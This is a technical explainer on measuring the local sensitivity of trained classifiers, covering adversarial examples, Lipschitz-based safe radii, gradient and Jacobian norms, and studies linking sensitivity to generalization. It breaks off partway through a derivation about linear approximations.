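# Measuring the local sensitivity of trained classifiers near data points

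## Local sensitivity and the smallest change that fools a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its local sensitivity near an input is the rate at which its output changes as the input changes slightly. Researchers measure this rate mostly because neural networks, the dominant kind of image classifier, can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still switch to a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. The measurement is a slope or a summary of many slopes, but researchers usually want to learn from it the smallest distance an input can move, in any direction, before the classifier's decision changes.

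A short theorem relates the size of the smallest change that fools a classifier to the classifier's steepest slope anywhere in a region around the input. That slope is very hard to compute for a large network, so much of the work on local sensitivity consists of approximating it and arguing about how useful the approximations are.

### Logits, margins and adversarial examples

A typical classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit of that class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. (A further function usually converts the logits to probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the decision depends on the logits alone.) Fix an input x₀ and the class that the classifier predicts there, and pick any rival class. The margin function for that rival is

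g(x) = (logit of the predicted class at x) − (logit of the rival class at x).

The margin g is positive at x₀, and the classifier chooses the rival class wherever g is negative. A classifier with ten classes has nine margin functions at each input, one for each rival, and its decision stays the same as long as all nine are positive. The simplest approach is to analyze one rival at a time and then take the worst case.

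In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. They posed the search for such inputs as an optimization problem in which the goal is to find the smallest change that moves an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest change that switches the predicted class to any other class. Szegedy and colleagues could not compute it exactly for neural networks, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimizer. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

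Szegedy and colleagues also compared deliberate changes with random ones. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1.7 times as large, caused no errors in the same network. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Testing random changes to an input may therefore reveal a good deal about the effect of typical changes but very little about the worst one.

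### Norms, gradients and Lipschitz constants

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of coordinate changes into one number. The usual choices are the p-norms. The p-norm of a change δ with coordinates δ₁, δ₂ and so on is the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, raised to the power 1/p. With p = 2 this is Euclidean length (ℓ₂), and with p = 1 it is the total of the absolute changes (ℓ₁). As p grows without limit, the p-norm approaches the largest absolute change to any single coordinate (ℓ∞). Shifting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ₂ and 78.4 in ℓ₁, so distances in different norms are not comparable.

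The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one output, or of the training loss, with respect to each input coordinate. For the margin function it is ∇g(x), and for a small change δ the margin moves by roughly the dot product ∇g(x)·δ. How large can that dot product get if the change may have size at most 1? The answer is the dual norm of the gradient:

‖v‖∗ = the largest value of v·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

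For a p-norm on input changes, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Suppose the margin's gradient is (3, 4). A change of ℓ₂ size 1 can move the margin by at most 5, the gradient's Euclidean length. A change of ℓ∞ size 1 can move it by up to 7, because both coordinates can shift by 1. A change of ℓ₁ size 1 can move it by up to 4, by changing only the second coordinate. A reported gradient norm therefore makes sense only together with the corresponding norm on input changes.

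The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per logit. Its norm is the largest first-order change in the whole output per unit of input change. The margin's gradient is the difference between two of these rows, so adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the Jacobian substantially without changing any margin or decision. A large Jacobian norm may therefore reflect changes in the logits that don't affect which class is predicted.

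Gradients and Jacobians describe a function's sensitivity at a single point, while a Lipschitz constant describes it over a region. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the local Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the region. If the region is the whole input space, the constant is global. For a smooth function with a single output, on a convex region (one without holes or dents, such as a ball), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in the region, which is why people measure gradients to find Lipschitz constants.

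Global constants are easier to bound. The product of the norms of a network's weight matrices gives an upper bound that covers every input, provided that the functions between the layers do not amplify changes. However, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, points out that such bounds can grow exponentially with depth, while the gradients near a given input may be far smaller. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, also observe that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. Even an exact global constant would reflect only these sharp transitions, however far they are from the input being studied.

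### The guarantee and its proof

Hein and Andriushchenko turned the local constant into a guarantee. Choose a norm and a radius R, and let L be the largest dual norm of ∇g over the ball of radius R around x₀. Then no change smaller than

min( g(x₀)/L , R )

lets the rival class win. The proof follows the margin along a straight line from the original input to the altered one.

1. Take any change δ whose size is below both g(x₀)/L and R. The point a fraction t of the way along the line is x₀ + tδ. Its distance from x₀ is t‖δ‖, which is less than R, so the whole line lies inside the ball.
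2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the margin is the accumulated slope along the line: g(x₀ + δ) − g(x₀) = ∫₀¹ ∇g(x₀ + tδ)·δ dt.
3. By the definition of the dual norm (for p-norms, this step is Hölder's inequality), the dot product inside the integral is never lower than −‖∇g(x₀ + tδ)‖∗ ‖δ‖.
4. Since the line stays in the ball, the gradient's dual norm along it never exceeds L. Hence g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖.
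5. Since ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x₀)/L, the right-hand side is positive. The predicted class still beats the rival.

To cover every rival, one computes the radius for each and keeps the smallest. If L is zero, the margin is constant throughout the ball and the radius is R. The radius must be capped at R because the slope bound in Step 4 holds only inside the ball, and the margin might fall faster outside it.

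The result is a safe radius, a distance from the input within which no change alters the predicted class. It holds against every attack method because the proof covers every δ within that radius, however it was chosen. For a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, the radius is also exact if inputs are unrestricted and R is large enough not to limit it. It then equals the distance to the nearest input where the decision flips, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient.

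*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives the same bound more briefly, starting from the Lipschitz property itself, and illustrates it with a one-dimensional margin g. The graph of g must stay inside the double cone formed by the lines through (x₀, g(x₀)) with slopes +L and −L. It therefore cannot reach zero any closer to x₀ than the falling line does, at a distance of g(x₀)/L.

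A variant of the theorem uses a single Lipschitz constant, that of the full vector of logits, instead of one for each rival class. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), proves that the decision stays the same within a radius equal to the margin over the strongest rival, divided by the product of 2^(1−1/p) and this constant. In the ℓ₂ norm, 2^(1−1/p) is √2. Like the Jacobian norm, the constant grows with movement that all the logits share, which makes the radius smaller even though such movement doesn't make the classifier any easier to fool.

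The guarantee requires a value for L that is certainly not too small. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for networks with a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function (the function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted input). Within the ball, a unit's weighted input can change by at most R times the length of its weight vector, which puts upper and lower limits on the unit's slope. Combining the worst case for every unit gives an upper limit on the margin's gradient. This limit is loose, because the worst cases need not all occur at the same input, but it is never too small. Because the theorem holds for every R, they then searched for the R that gives the largest radius.

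Hein and Andriushchenko compared the local radii with those from the global constant on networks with 1,024 hidden units. On MNIST, the global radius averaged between 21% and 69% of the local radius, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it averaged between 13% and 24%, so the local radius was up to about eight times as large. They expected this gap to make global constants useless for deep networks, and left tight bounds for such networks as a major open problem.

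The same paper proposed a training penalty based on the theorem, equal to the average squared length of the differences between the logits' gradients at the training points. On MNIST, the penalty raised both the guaranteed radii and the sizes of the adversarial changes that an attack needed. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees did not improve significantly. In a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty made the required adversarial changes two to three times larger than standard alternatives did, with slightly lower accuracy. No guarantee could be computed for this network, so the paper reports only what its attack found. Reducing the gradient differences at the training points also does not necessarily reduce them throughout the ball, where the theorem depends on them.

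### Networks with kinks

The proof assumes that g has a gradient everywhere. Many neural networks do not, because their hidden units apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has no derivative at zero. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, and its gradient is undefined where linear pieces with different slopes meet.

Weng and colleagues extended the guarantee to ReLU networks. Along a straight line between two inputs, the slope of the network's output changes at only finitely many points, so the calculus argument applies to each stretch between them and the results can be added up. In the definition of L, the largest one-sided slope in any direction replaces the gradient's dual norm.

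Jordan and Dimakis prove a more general statement using Clarke's generalized Jacobian, a tool from the 1970s. At a kink, the generalized Jacobian consists of the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero the limits are 0 and 1, so the generalized derivative is the whole interval from 0 to 1. For functions with one output or many, the local Lipschitz constant over an open region is the largest norm of any generalized Jacobian in that region. An average of matrices cannot have a larger norm than the largest among them, so including the kinks does not raise the maximum above its value over the smooth points.

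Automatic differentiation software can return the wrong slope where the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, treats ReLU's slope at zero as 0 and returns 2 for this function at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that such errors cannot occur for almost all settings of a ReLU network's weights, so in practice this is a small problem compared with finding the steepest facet.

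### A worked example in one dimension

Consider an input with a single coordinate and the margin function

g(x) = 1 − 0.1x − 9 max(0, x − 0.2),

with x₀ = 0 and R = 1. The margin starts at 1 and declines gently, with slope −0.1, until x = 0.2. Beyond that point it plunges with slope −9.1. Solving g(x) = 0 on the steep part gives x = 2.8/9.1, or about 0.308. To the left of zero the margin only rises. The minimum adversarial distortion is therefore 0.308.

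The slope at the data point is 0.1. Dividing the margin by this slope suggests that the decision holds out to a distance of 10, which is wrong by a factor of more than thirty. The measurement is correct, but the slope at zero gives no information about how the function changes at 0.2.

The largest slope in the ball is 9.1, so the theorem gives a safe radius of 1/9.1, or about 0.11. This is correct but conservative, because it is roughly a third of the true distance.

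Suppose we estimate the largest slope by drawing points uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Each point has a 40% chance of landing on the steep part. If at least one does, the sampled maximum (the largest gradient norm among the sampled points) is 9.1 and the radius is 0.11, as before. If all of them miss, the sampled maximum is 0.1, the quotient is 10, and the cap at R reduces the reported radius to 1, which is still more than three times the distance at which the decision flips. The probability that every point misses is 60% with one point and about 0.6% with ten.

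| Slope used | Value | Margin ÷ slope | After the cap at R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the data point | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Largest in the ball | 9.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Largest in samples, steep part missed | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Largest in samples, steep part hit | 9.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Ten samples are nearly enough here because the input has one coordinate and the steep part fills much of the interval. MNIST images have 784 coordinates, and the ImageNet photographs in Weng and colleagues' experiments have 150,528.

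The example also shows why the guaranteed radius is smaller than the true distance to the flip. Between x = 0 and the flip at 0.308, the margin falls at an average rate of 3.25, and dividing the margin at x = 0 by 3.25 gives the true distance. The integral in step 2 of the proof contains this average, but step 4 replaces it with the maximum, as if the margin fell at its steepest rate from the start. The choice of R can close part of the gap. With R = 0.2, the ball stops at the kink, L drops to 0.1, and the guarantee becomes min(10, 0.2) = 0.2. With R slightly larger, L jumps to 9.1 and the radius falls back to 0.11.

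### Which way the errors run

Because L is in the denominator, underestimating it overstates the safe radius, while overestimating it gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid. An upper bound on L therefore yields a certified bound, a radius that provably does not exceed the minimum adversarial distortion. The sampled maximum can never exceed the true maximum over the ball, so the radius computed from it is never smaller than the one the theorem supports and may be much larger.

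An underestimate of L can still give a safe radius, because the guarantee has slack. In the example, any estimate of 3.25 or more gives a safe radius, so the estimate can fall below the true value of 9.1 by a factor of up to 2.8. But confirming this requires knowing the true distance, which is the unknown the method is meant to determine.

A large L also does not prove that an adversarial example is close by. The theorem shows only that a small L rules out nearby adversarial examples. In the earlier example, if the steep part sloped upwards, L would be about as large, but the margin would never reach zero within the ball.

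Attacks instead give an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the minimum is at most 0.5. How close the bound is to the true minimum depends on how good the attack is. The figure of 0.058 that Szegedy and colleagues obtained on MNIST is an upper bound, so a better search could only have lowered it. An attack that finds nothing shows very little, because the search may have missed an example that exists.

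The true distance is therefore at least the certified lower bound and at most the distance found by an attack. An estimate can be smaller or larger than any of these three values. The best-known estimate is the CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced alongside their version of the theorem. It puts a value of L inferred from sampled gradients into the lower-bound formula min(g(x₀)/L, R), so the result may exceed the true distance. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", which is logically correct however accurate the score is in practice. Luo and colleagues also say that CLEVER yields no formal certificate, and that methods which compute L exactly work only for small networks. For large networks, an estimate may still be the most informative number available, but it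 needs checking against other evidence.

An attack can show that an estimated safe radius is too large, but not that it is correct. If the estimate is larger than the attack distance for the same input and norm, it is wrong, because an adversarial example lies inside the supposedly safe ball. A smaller estimate may still be too large, because the attack may have missed a closer adversarial example. In the worked example, an attack that stopped at 0.35 would refute a reported safe radius of 1 but not one of 0.32, which is also too large because the decision flips at 0.308.

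## Gradient and Jacobian norms measured at data points

The simplest way to measure local sensitivity is to take derivatives at the data points, without examining the ball around each one. The result depends on the output differentiated, the norm, and the method of combining values across points, so the "Jacobian norms" reported in two studies may be different quantities.

### Logits, probabilities or loss

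The function that usually converts logits to probabilities is the softmax. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is the softmax's own Jacobian multiplied by the Jacobian of the logits. If s is the vector of probabilities, the softmax's Jacobian is

diag(s) − ssᵀ,

a matrix with sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. Its norm never exceeds 1/2 in any p-norm, as Nair proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025). Many earlier papers had assumed a limit of 1. In the Euclidean norm, the matrix comes close to 1/2 only when two classes hold about half the probability each. When one class holds nearly all of it, every entry is close to zero.

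The softmax's Jacobian maps any change shared equally by all logits to zero, so measuring probabilities instead of logits excludes movement that cannot affect the decision. But it can also miss steep changes in the logits where the network is confident, because the probabilities are almost flat there.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. *Neural Expansion* (2026) proves that the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits has length at most √2(1 − p). The loss gradient thus vanishes where the network is confident and right. Where the network is confident and wrong, the Jacobian of the probabilities vanishes but the loss gradient does not.

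In a two-class classifier, the predicted class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the margin. The gradient of that probability is p(1 − p)∇g, and if the prediction is correct, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇g. Suppose an input has a margin of 2 and a margin gradient of length 1. Multiplying both logits by 5 at every input changes neither the decisions nor the minimum adversarial distortion.

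| Quantity at the input | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 10 |
| Gradient norm of the margin | 1 | 5 |
| Margin ÷ gradient norm | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| Gradient norm of that probability | 0.105 | 0.00023 |
| Gradient norm of the loss | 0.119 | 0.00023 |

The second classifier appears five times as sensitive as the first when measured by the gradient norm of the margin, but more than 400 times less sensitive when measured by that of the probability. Only the ratio of the margin to its gradient norm is the same for both. A gradient norm reported without the margin is therefore a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary, particularly when comparing networks whose logits differ in scale.

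### Frobenius and spectral norms

For a single output, the dual norm from the robustness theorem is the natural measure of the gradient's length. A Jacobian has several possible norms. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the worst-case norm defined earlier, with Euclidean lengths for both input and output.

The Frobenius norm describes the response to random noise. Let η be a small noise vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To first order, the output changes by Jη, and the average squared size of that change is

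E‖Jη‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ E[ηⱼηₖ] = σ² Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = σ²‖J‖F².

The middle step holds because E[ηⱼηₖ] is σ² when j = k and zero otherwise. The typical (root-mean-square) change in the output is therefore σ‖J‖F.

Compare two small Jacobians:

A = [5 0; 0 5] and B = [7 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The squared entries sum to 50 in both, so both have a Frobenius norm of about 7.07, and both respond equally to random noise on average. Their spectral norms are 5 and 7. Matrix A amplifies every direction equally, whereas B amplifies the first coordinate seven times as much as the second. An adversary who can choose the direction gains 40% more from B than from A, and the Frobenius norm doesn't register the difference.

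The "average" measure, 7.07, is larger than either worst case because the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate, so with d coordinates its typical length is σ√d. Per unit of length, the typical response is ‖J‖F/√d, which is 5 for both matrices.

With many input coordinates, the division by √d matters far more than the choice between the two norms. The Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm and at most √k times as large, where k is the number of outputs, so with ten classes they differ by a factor of at most 3.2. For a single output the norms are equal, but a random input change typically moves the output only 1/√d as much as a change of the same length along the gradient. The value of √d is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 388 for the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph. This difference helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found a network that withstood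 random noise but failed under smaller adversarial changes.

Computing a large Jacobian in full takes a lot of time and memory, but software can multiply it by a vector without forming the matrix. The standard way to find the spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the Jacobian amplifies most. Stopping too early underestimates the norm.

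Other norms can be harder to find this way. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) studied the length of a matrix's longest row in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*. For a Jacobian, this length is the greatest change in any one output per unit of Euclidean input change. They show that an existing iterative method can underestimate it, and so understate sensitivity even at the point where the method is applied. For the matrix [2 0; 0 1], the method returns 1 instead of 2 with a probability of about 30%. Their replacement uses random vectors to estimate which row is longest, then computes that row's length exactly.

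### Mean or maximum over the points

The mean norm over a data set describes the classifier's sensitivity at typical inputs. The maximum is a lower bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant over any convex region that contains the points, provided that the norm matches the distances used to define the constant. The mean is also a lower bound, but a weaker one.

Recent studies of transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually differentiate one layer with respect to its own input instead of the whole network. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports spectral norms for the layers of GPT-2-Medium, estimated by power iteration. In layers 14 to 20, the mean norm over test inputs was below 1, so on average these layers shrank small changes even in the worst direction. However, only layer 20 had a norm below 1 for every test input. Each of the other six layers could amplify a small change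 to at least one test input.

A third option is to average the Jacobian matrices and analyze the mean. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) describes exact Jacobians for 1,000 samples in each of 32 layers, for models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The Frobenius norms come from the individual matrices, but the eigenvalues from their mean. Averaging the matrices can cancel sensitivity. If an output rises with slope 1 at one input and falls with slope 1 at another, the mean slope is zero, even though the output is sensitive at both inputs.

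The maximum is the more relevant summary for the smallest change that fools a classifier, because the theorem requires the steepest slope. However, that slope is taken over the ball around one input, and the other points in a data set generally lie outside that ball. The maximum over a data set can therefore be far larger than the local constant near a given image if the steepest point lies elsewhere, or far smaller if the function is steep between the data points.

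### Average sensitivity and generalization

In the largest early study of these norms, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) asked whether the norms predict how well a network performs on new data. They measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the probabilities and averaged it over test images. They studied only fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They also counted transitions, the points along a path through input space at which a hidden unit moves from one linear piece of its activation function to another.

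Their first experiment compared sensitivity near the training data with sensitivity far from it. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network, with 200 units per layer, on MNIST 128 times, measured the Jacobian norm along closed paths in input space, and averaged the results. Some paths were ellipses through three training images. Others were random ellipses that almost certainly passed nowhere near a real digit, though their points were on average as far from the origin as the training images.

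The norm was roughly constant along the random ellipses, but along the ellipses through training images it fell sharply near each image and rose again between images. It rose less between images of the same digit than between images of different digits, presumably because a blend of two sevens looks more like a digit than a blend of a seven and a three does.

Part of this dip may reflect confidence. A network that classifies its training images correctly usually assigns them probabilities near 1, where the softmax output changes little even if the logits change. The number of transitions, which does not depend on the softmax, was also lower near the training images, so the network does behave more simply there. But this number measures how often the slope changes, not how steep it is, so the experiment does not show how much of the dip would remain in the logits.

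The dip also makes it risky to extrapolate from the sensitivity measured at a data point, because a network that is flattest at the data and steeper nearby has the same shape as the one-dimensional example in the previous section.

For the main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings. The networks were 1 to 65,536 units wide and 2 to 65 layers deep, and each used one of five activation functions and one of five training algorithms. To separate performance on new data from the ability to fit the training data, they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, they accepted a training accuracy of 99.9% and kept 2,097.

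They tried to predict the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on the training images and on the test images. Networks with smaller average Jacobian norms tended to have smaller gaps. The same held in a smaller, more uniform experiment that covered all four of their data sets. The Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well. The number of parameters was a poor predictor, since the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many as the smallest one able to fit the data. The number of transitions also failed as a general predictor, because it depends heavily on how many units a network has.

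Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect:

- true or random training labels;
- training with or without randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images;
- ReLU or another activation function;
- updates computed from small batches or from the whole training set.

In each comparison, the choice that improved generalization also lowered the Jacobian norm. The average norm is therefore useful for comparing networks, but these results do not imply that, within one network, an image with a small norm is far from the decision boundary.

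The experiment on single test images addressed that question more directly. For each data set, Novak and colleagues took five networks that fitted the training data and plotted the Jacobian norm at each of 1,000 test images against the loss on that image. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

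They explained this with an approximation. Suppose that the gradients of the individual logits have about the same length for every class and every input. Then the gradient of the correct class's probability p has length

‖∇p‖₂ ≈ k·p(1 − p),

where k is nearly constant. For ten classes, k lies between 1.05√M and 1.41√M, where M is the average squared gradient length of a single logit. The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, and it is about 0.001 both when p is 0.999 and when p is 0.001. A confident mistake therefore produces about the same small value as a confident correct answer. Measurements on a CIFAR-10 network agreed well with the approximation.

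To the extent that the approximation holds, the gradient of the probability at a single point is a function of the probability itself, so its norm adds little information if the network's confidence is already known. Many images with high norms are misclassified, as expected, because the network is undecided on them.

Novak and colleagues described their subject as "average-case sensitivity" and "typical generalization", in contrast to the highly specific changes that adversarial attacks use. The Frobenius norm, averaged over test images, suits that purpose because it averages over directions and then over inputs, whereas the minimum adversarial distortion depends on the worst direction at one input.

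### The steepest data point

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed the spectral norm of the Jacobian of the network's outputs before the softmax. They used its maximum over the training points as a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For an upper bound, they multiplied the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers.

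They also tried a more direct lower bound, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two training points. For one network late in training, it was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. Two data points are usually far apart, and the ratio between them averages out the steep and flat stretches along the way. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless measures ratios for 1,000 pairs of data points on randomly altered versions of a model. It reports both the average and the maximum, and notes that only the maximum corresponds to the Lipschitz constant.

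Using logits instead of probabilities also changes how the Jacobian norm relates to errors. Novak and colleagues, who used probabilities, found a close but curved relationship between an image's Jacobian norm and its loss. With logits, Khromov and Singh found a correlation of only 0.03 for a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, although misclassified images had high norms more often. The likely reason is that the Jacobian of the logits lacks the factor p(1 − p), which ties the norm to the network's confidence.

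Khromov and Singh found that the Lipschitz constant grows a great deal during training. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small data set of 40-number signals modelled on MNIST. With 256 hidden units, the largest Jacobian norm grew to 63 times its initial value, and the upper bound on the constant grew to 66 times its initial value. With 65,536 units, the norm grew to 40 times its initial value and the upper bound to 10 times.

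Growth in these norms does not by itself show that the decision boundary moved closer to the data, because margins usually grow during training too. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits even after every answer is correct, and multiplying all the logits by the same factor increases the norms without changing any distance to the boundary. Khromov and Singh considered whether this explained the growth and found similar growth with a squared-error loss, which gives each output a fixed target. Cross-entropy is therefore not the full explanation, but the growth cannot be converted into distances without the margins.

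They found a clearer pattern when they compared networks of different widths. On CIFAR-100, with its classes grouped into 20 broader ones, the mean norm, the maximum norm and the upper bound all rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit the training images, then fell. The test loss followed the same curve. This is consistent with Novak and colleagues' finding that less sensitive networks generalize better.

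For large networks, the two bounds are far apart. Khromov and Singh evaluated ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 200,000 ImageNet images and found that they differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10²⁷. Vision transformers have no finite upper bound of this kind, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

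The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. For all of ImageNet, it requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that calculating them all once would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used a subset.

### Does the steepest data point track the true constant?

The two bounds are far apart, and Khromov and Singh argue, with several pieces of evidence, that the lower one is closer to the truth. They claim that the largest norm at the data points is close to the "effective" Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope in and around the part of input space where data occur.

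On MNIST1D, they repeated the measurement on the 4,000 training points, the 1,000 test points and a million mixtures of two points in various proportions. The new maximum was much closer to the original maximum than to the upper bound.

The ImageNet experiment used ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50. The 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms were averaged in pairs, and the norms were measured at the averaged images. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by a factor of less than two.

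The third piece of evidence is a toy problem small enough to measure almost exhaustively. Khromov and Singh drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters in the plane and trained a small ReLU network to classify all of them correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the data points was 135.8, within 6% of the 144.2 found by densely sampling one million points from the surrounding square. Doubling the square's width did not change the sampled value. The upper bound was 389.1. Khromov and Singh attribute the close agreement between the data points and the dense sample to the network being steepest near its decision boundary, which runs close to the training points.

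The evidence makes a good case against the layer-product bound, but a weaker case that the data-point maximum is accurate. The bound is wrong by tens of orders of magnitude, so the true constant could be a thousand times the data-point maximum and still be far nearer to it than to the bound. Much smaller errors matter for a safe radius. The factor of two from the hard mixtures is negligible next to a gap of 10⁴⁰, but doubling the slope halves the radius.

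The dense sampling used in the toy problem does not extend easily to larger inputs. In two dimensions, a million evenly spread points cover the square at intervals of about 0.01, so only a very small steep region could be missed. A grid with just two values per coordinate needs about a trillion points for the 40 coordinates of MNIST1D and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 coordinates of MNIST. The million mixtures in the MNIST1D check lie on line segments between data points and leave almost all of the surrounding space unexamined.

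Khromov and Singh's own figures show that the maximum depends on how many points one measures. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they compared random subsets with the full training set:

| Images measured | Average maximum norm | Shortfall from the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 10.5% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 5.9% |

Each doubling of the sample adds about 13 to 15 to the maximum, with little sign of levelling off. The table measures the shortfall from the full training set's maximum (about 279), so the shortfall must reach zero at that set and cannot show that the maximum is approaching the true constant. A larger collection of images would probably have produced a larger maximum. The networks that Khromov and Singh tested on CIFAR-10 also had norm distributions with long right tails, where a few images had much higher norms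 than the rest. A sample can easily miss those images.

A simple construction shows how badly the inference can fail. All the data points and all their mixtures lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every point. Choose a data point x₀ at a corner of the hull, and a direction w of length 1 in which x₀ lies further out than any other data point. Now add one hidden unit to the network, so that the rival class's logit gains the term

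c · max(0, w·(x − x₀) − 0.01).

This term and its gradient are zero at every data point and every mixture, so every Jacobian norm measured there stays the same. But 0.01 beyond x₀ in the direction w, the rival's logit starts to rise with slope c. If the margin at x₀ is 1 and otherwise stays constant in that direction, setting c = 1,000 flips the prediction to the rival at a distance of 0.011. A larger c and a smaller offset can bring the flip arbitrarily close to x₀ without changing any of the measurements.

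Ordinary training may never produce such a contrived unit. Khromov and Singh also took measurements at inputs with added Gaussian noise and inputs altered by an attack, which can fall outside the hull, and the maximum changed little in either case. For the networks they trained, this evidence makes the data-point maximum a reasonable way to follow trends across training runs or network sizes. However, the maximum does not give an upper limit on the slope near any particular image, which a safe radius requires.

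## When small gradients at data points predict resistance to attack

Combined with the margin, the gradient at a data point gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Near x₀, the margin is approximately linear:

g(x₀ + δ) ≈ g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀)·δ.

By the definition of the dual norm, a change of size r can lower the right-hand side by at most r‖∇g(x₀)‖∗, and some change of that size achieves this. The linear approximation therefore first reaches zero at a distance of

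g(x₀) / ‖∇g(x₀)‖∗.

The smallest such value over all rival classes is the first-order estimate of the minimum adversarial distortion. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a training method by Elsayed and colleagues that pushes training images away from the boundary, using this estimate instead of the exact distance because it takes less computation.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the same duality determines the best attack on the linear approximation. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack moves every coordinate by the full amount allowed, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step to increase the training loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and stays within the allowed distance.

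Estimating an image's distance to the decision boundary requires the logit margin as well as the gradient, because rescaling the logits changes the gradient norm without changing any decision. Within one network, the margin alone is sometimes enough. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found correlations of up to 0.86 between an image's logit margin and its distance to the boundary in robust networks, though the correlations were weaker in two of them. If the gradient norm were the same at every image and the linear approximation held, the distance would be proportional to the margin.

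### How wrong the linear approximation can be

Suppose that g is smooth and that, in the region of interest, its second derivative along any direction of size 1 lies between −C and C. Write m for the margin at x₀ and G for the gradient's dual norm there. By Taylor's theorem, the margin at distance r differs from its linear approximation by at most Cr²/2. It therefore stays positive as long as m − Gr − Cr²/2 is positive, which holds for every distance below

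2m / (G + √(G² + 2Cm)).

In the steepest downhill direction, the margin is at most m − Gr + Cr²/2. If G² is at least 2Cm, this expression reaches zero, so the boundary is no further away than

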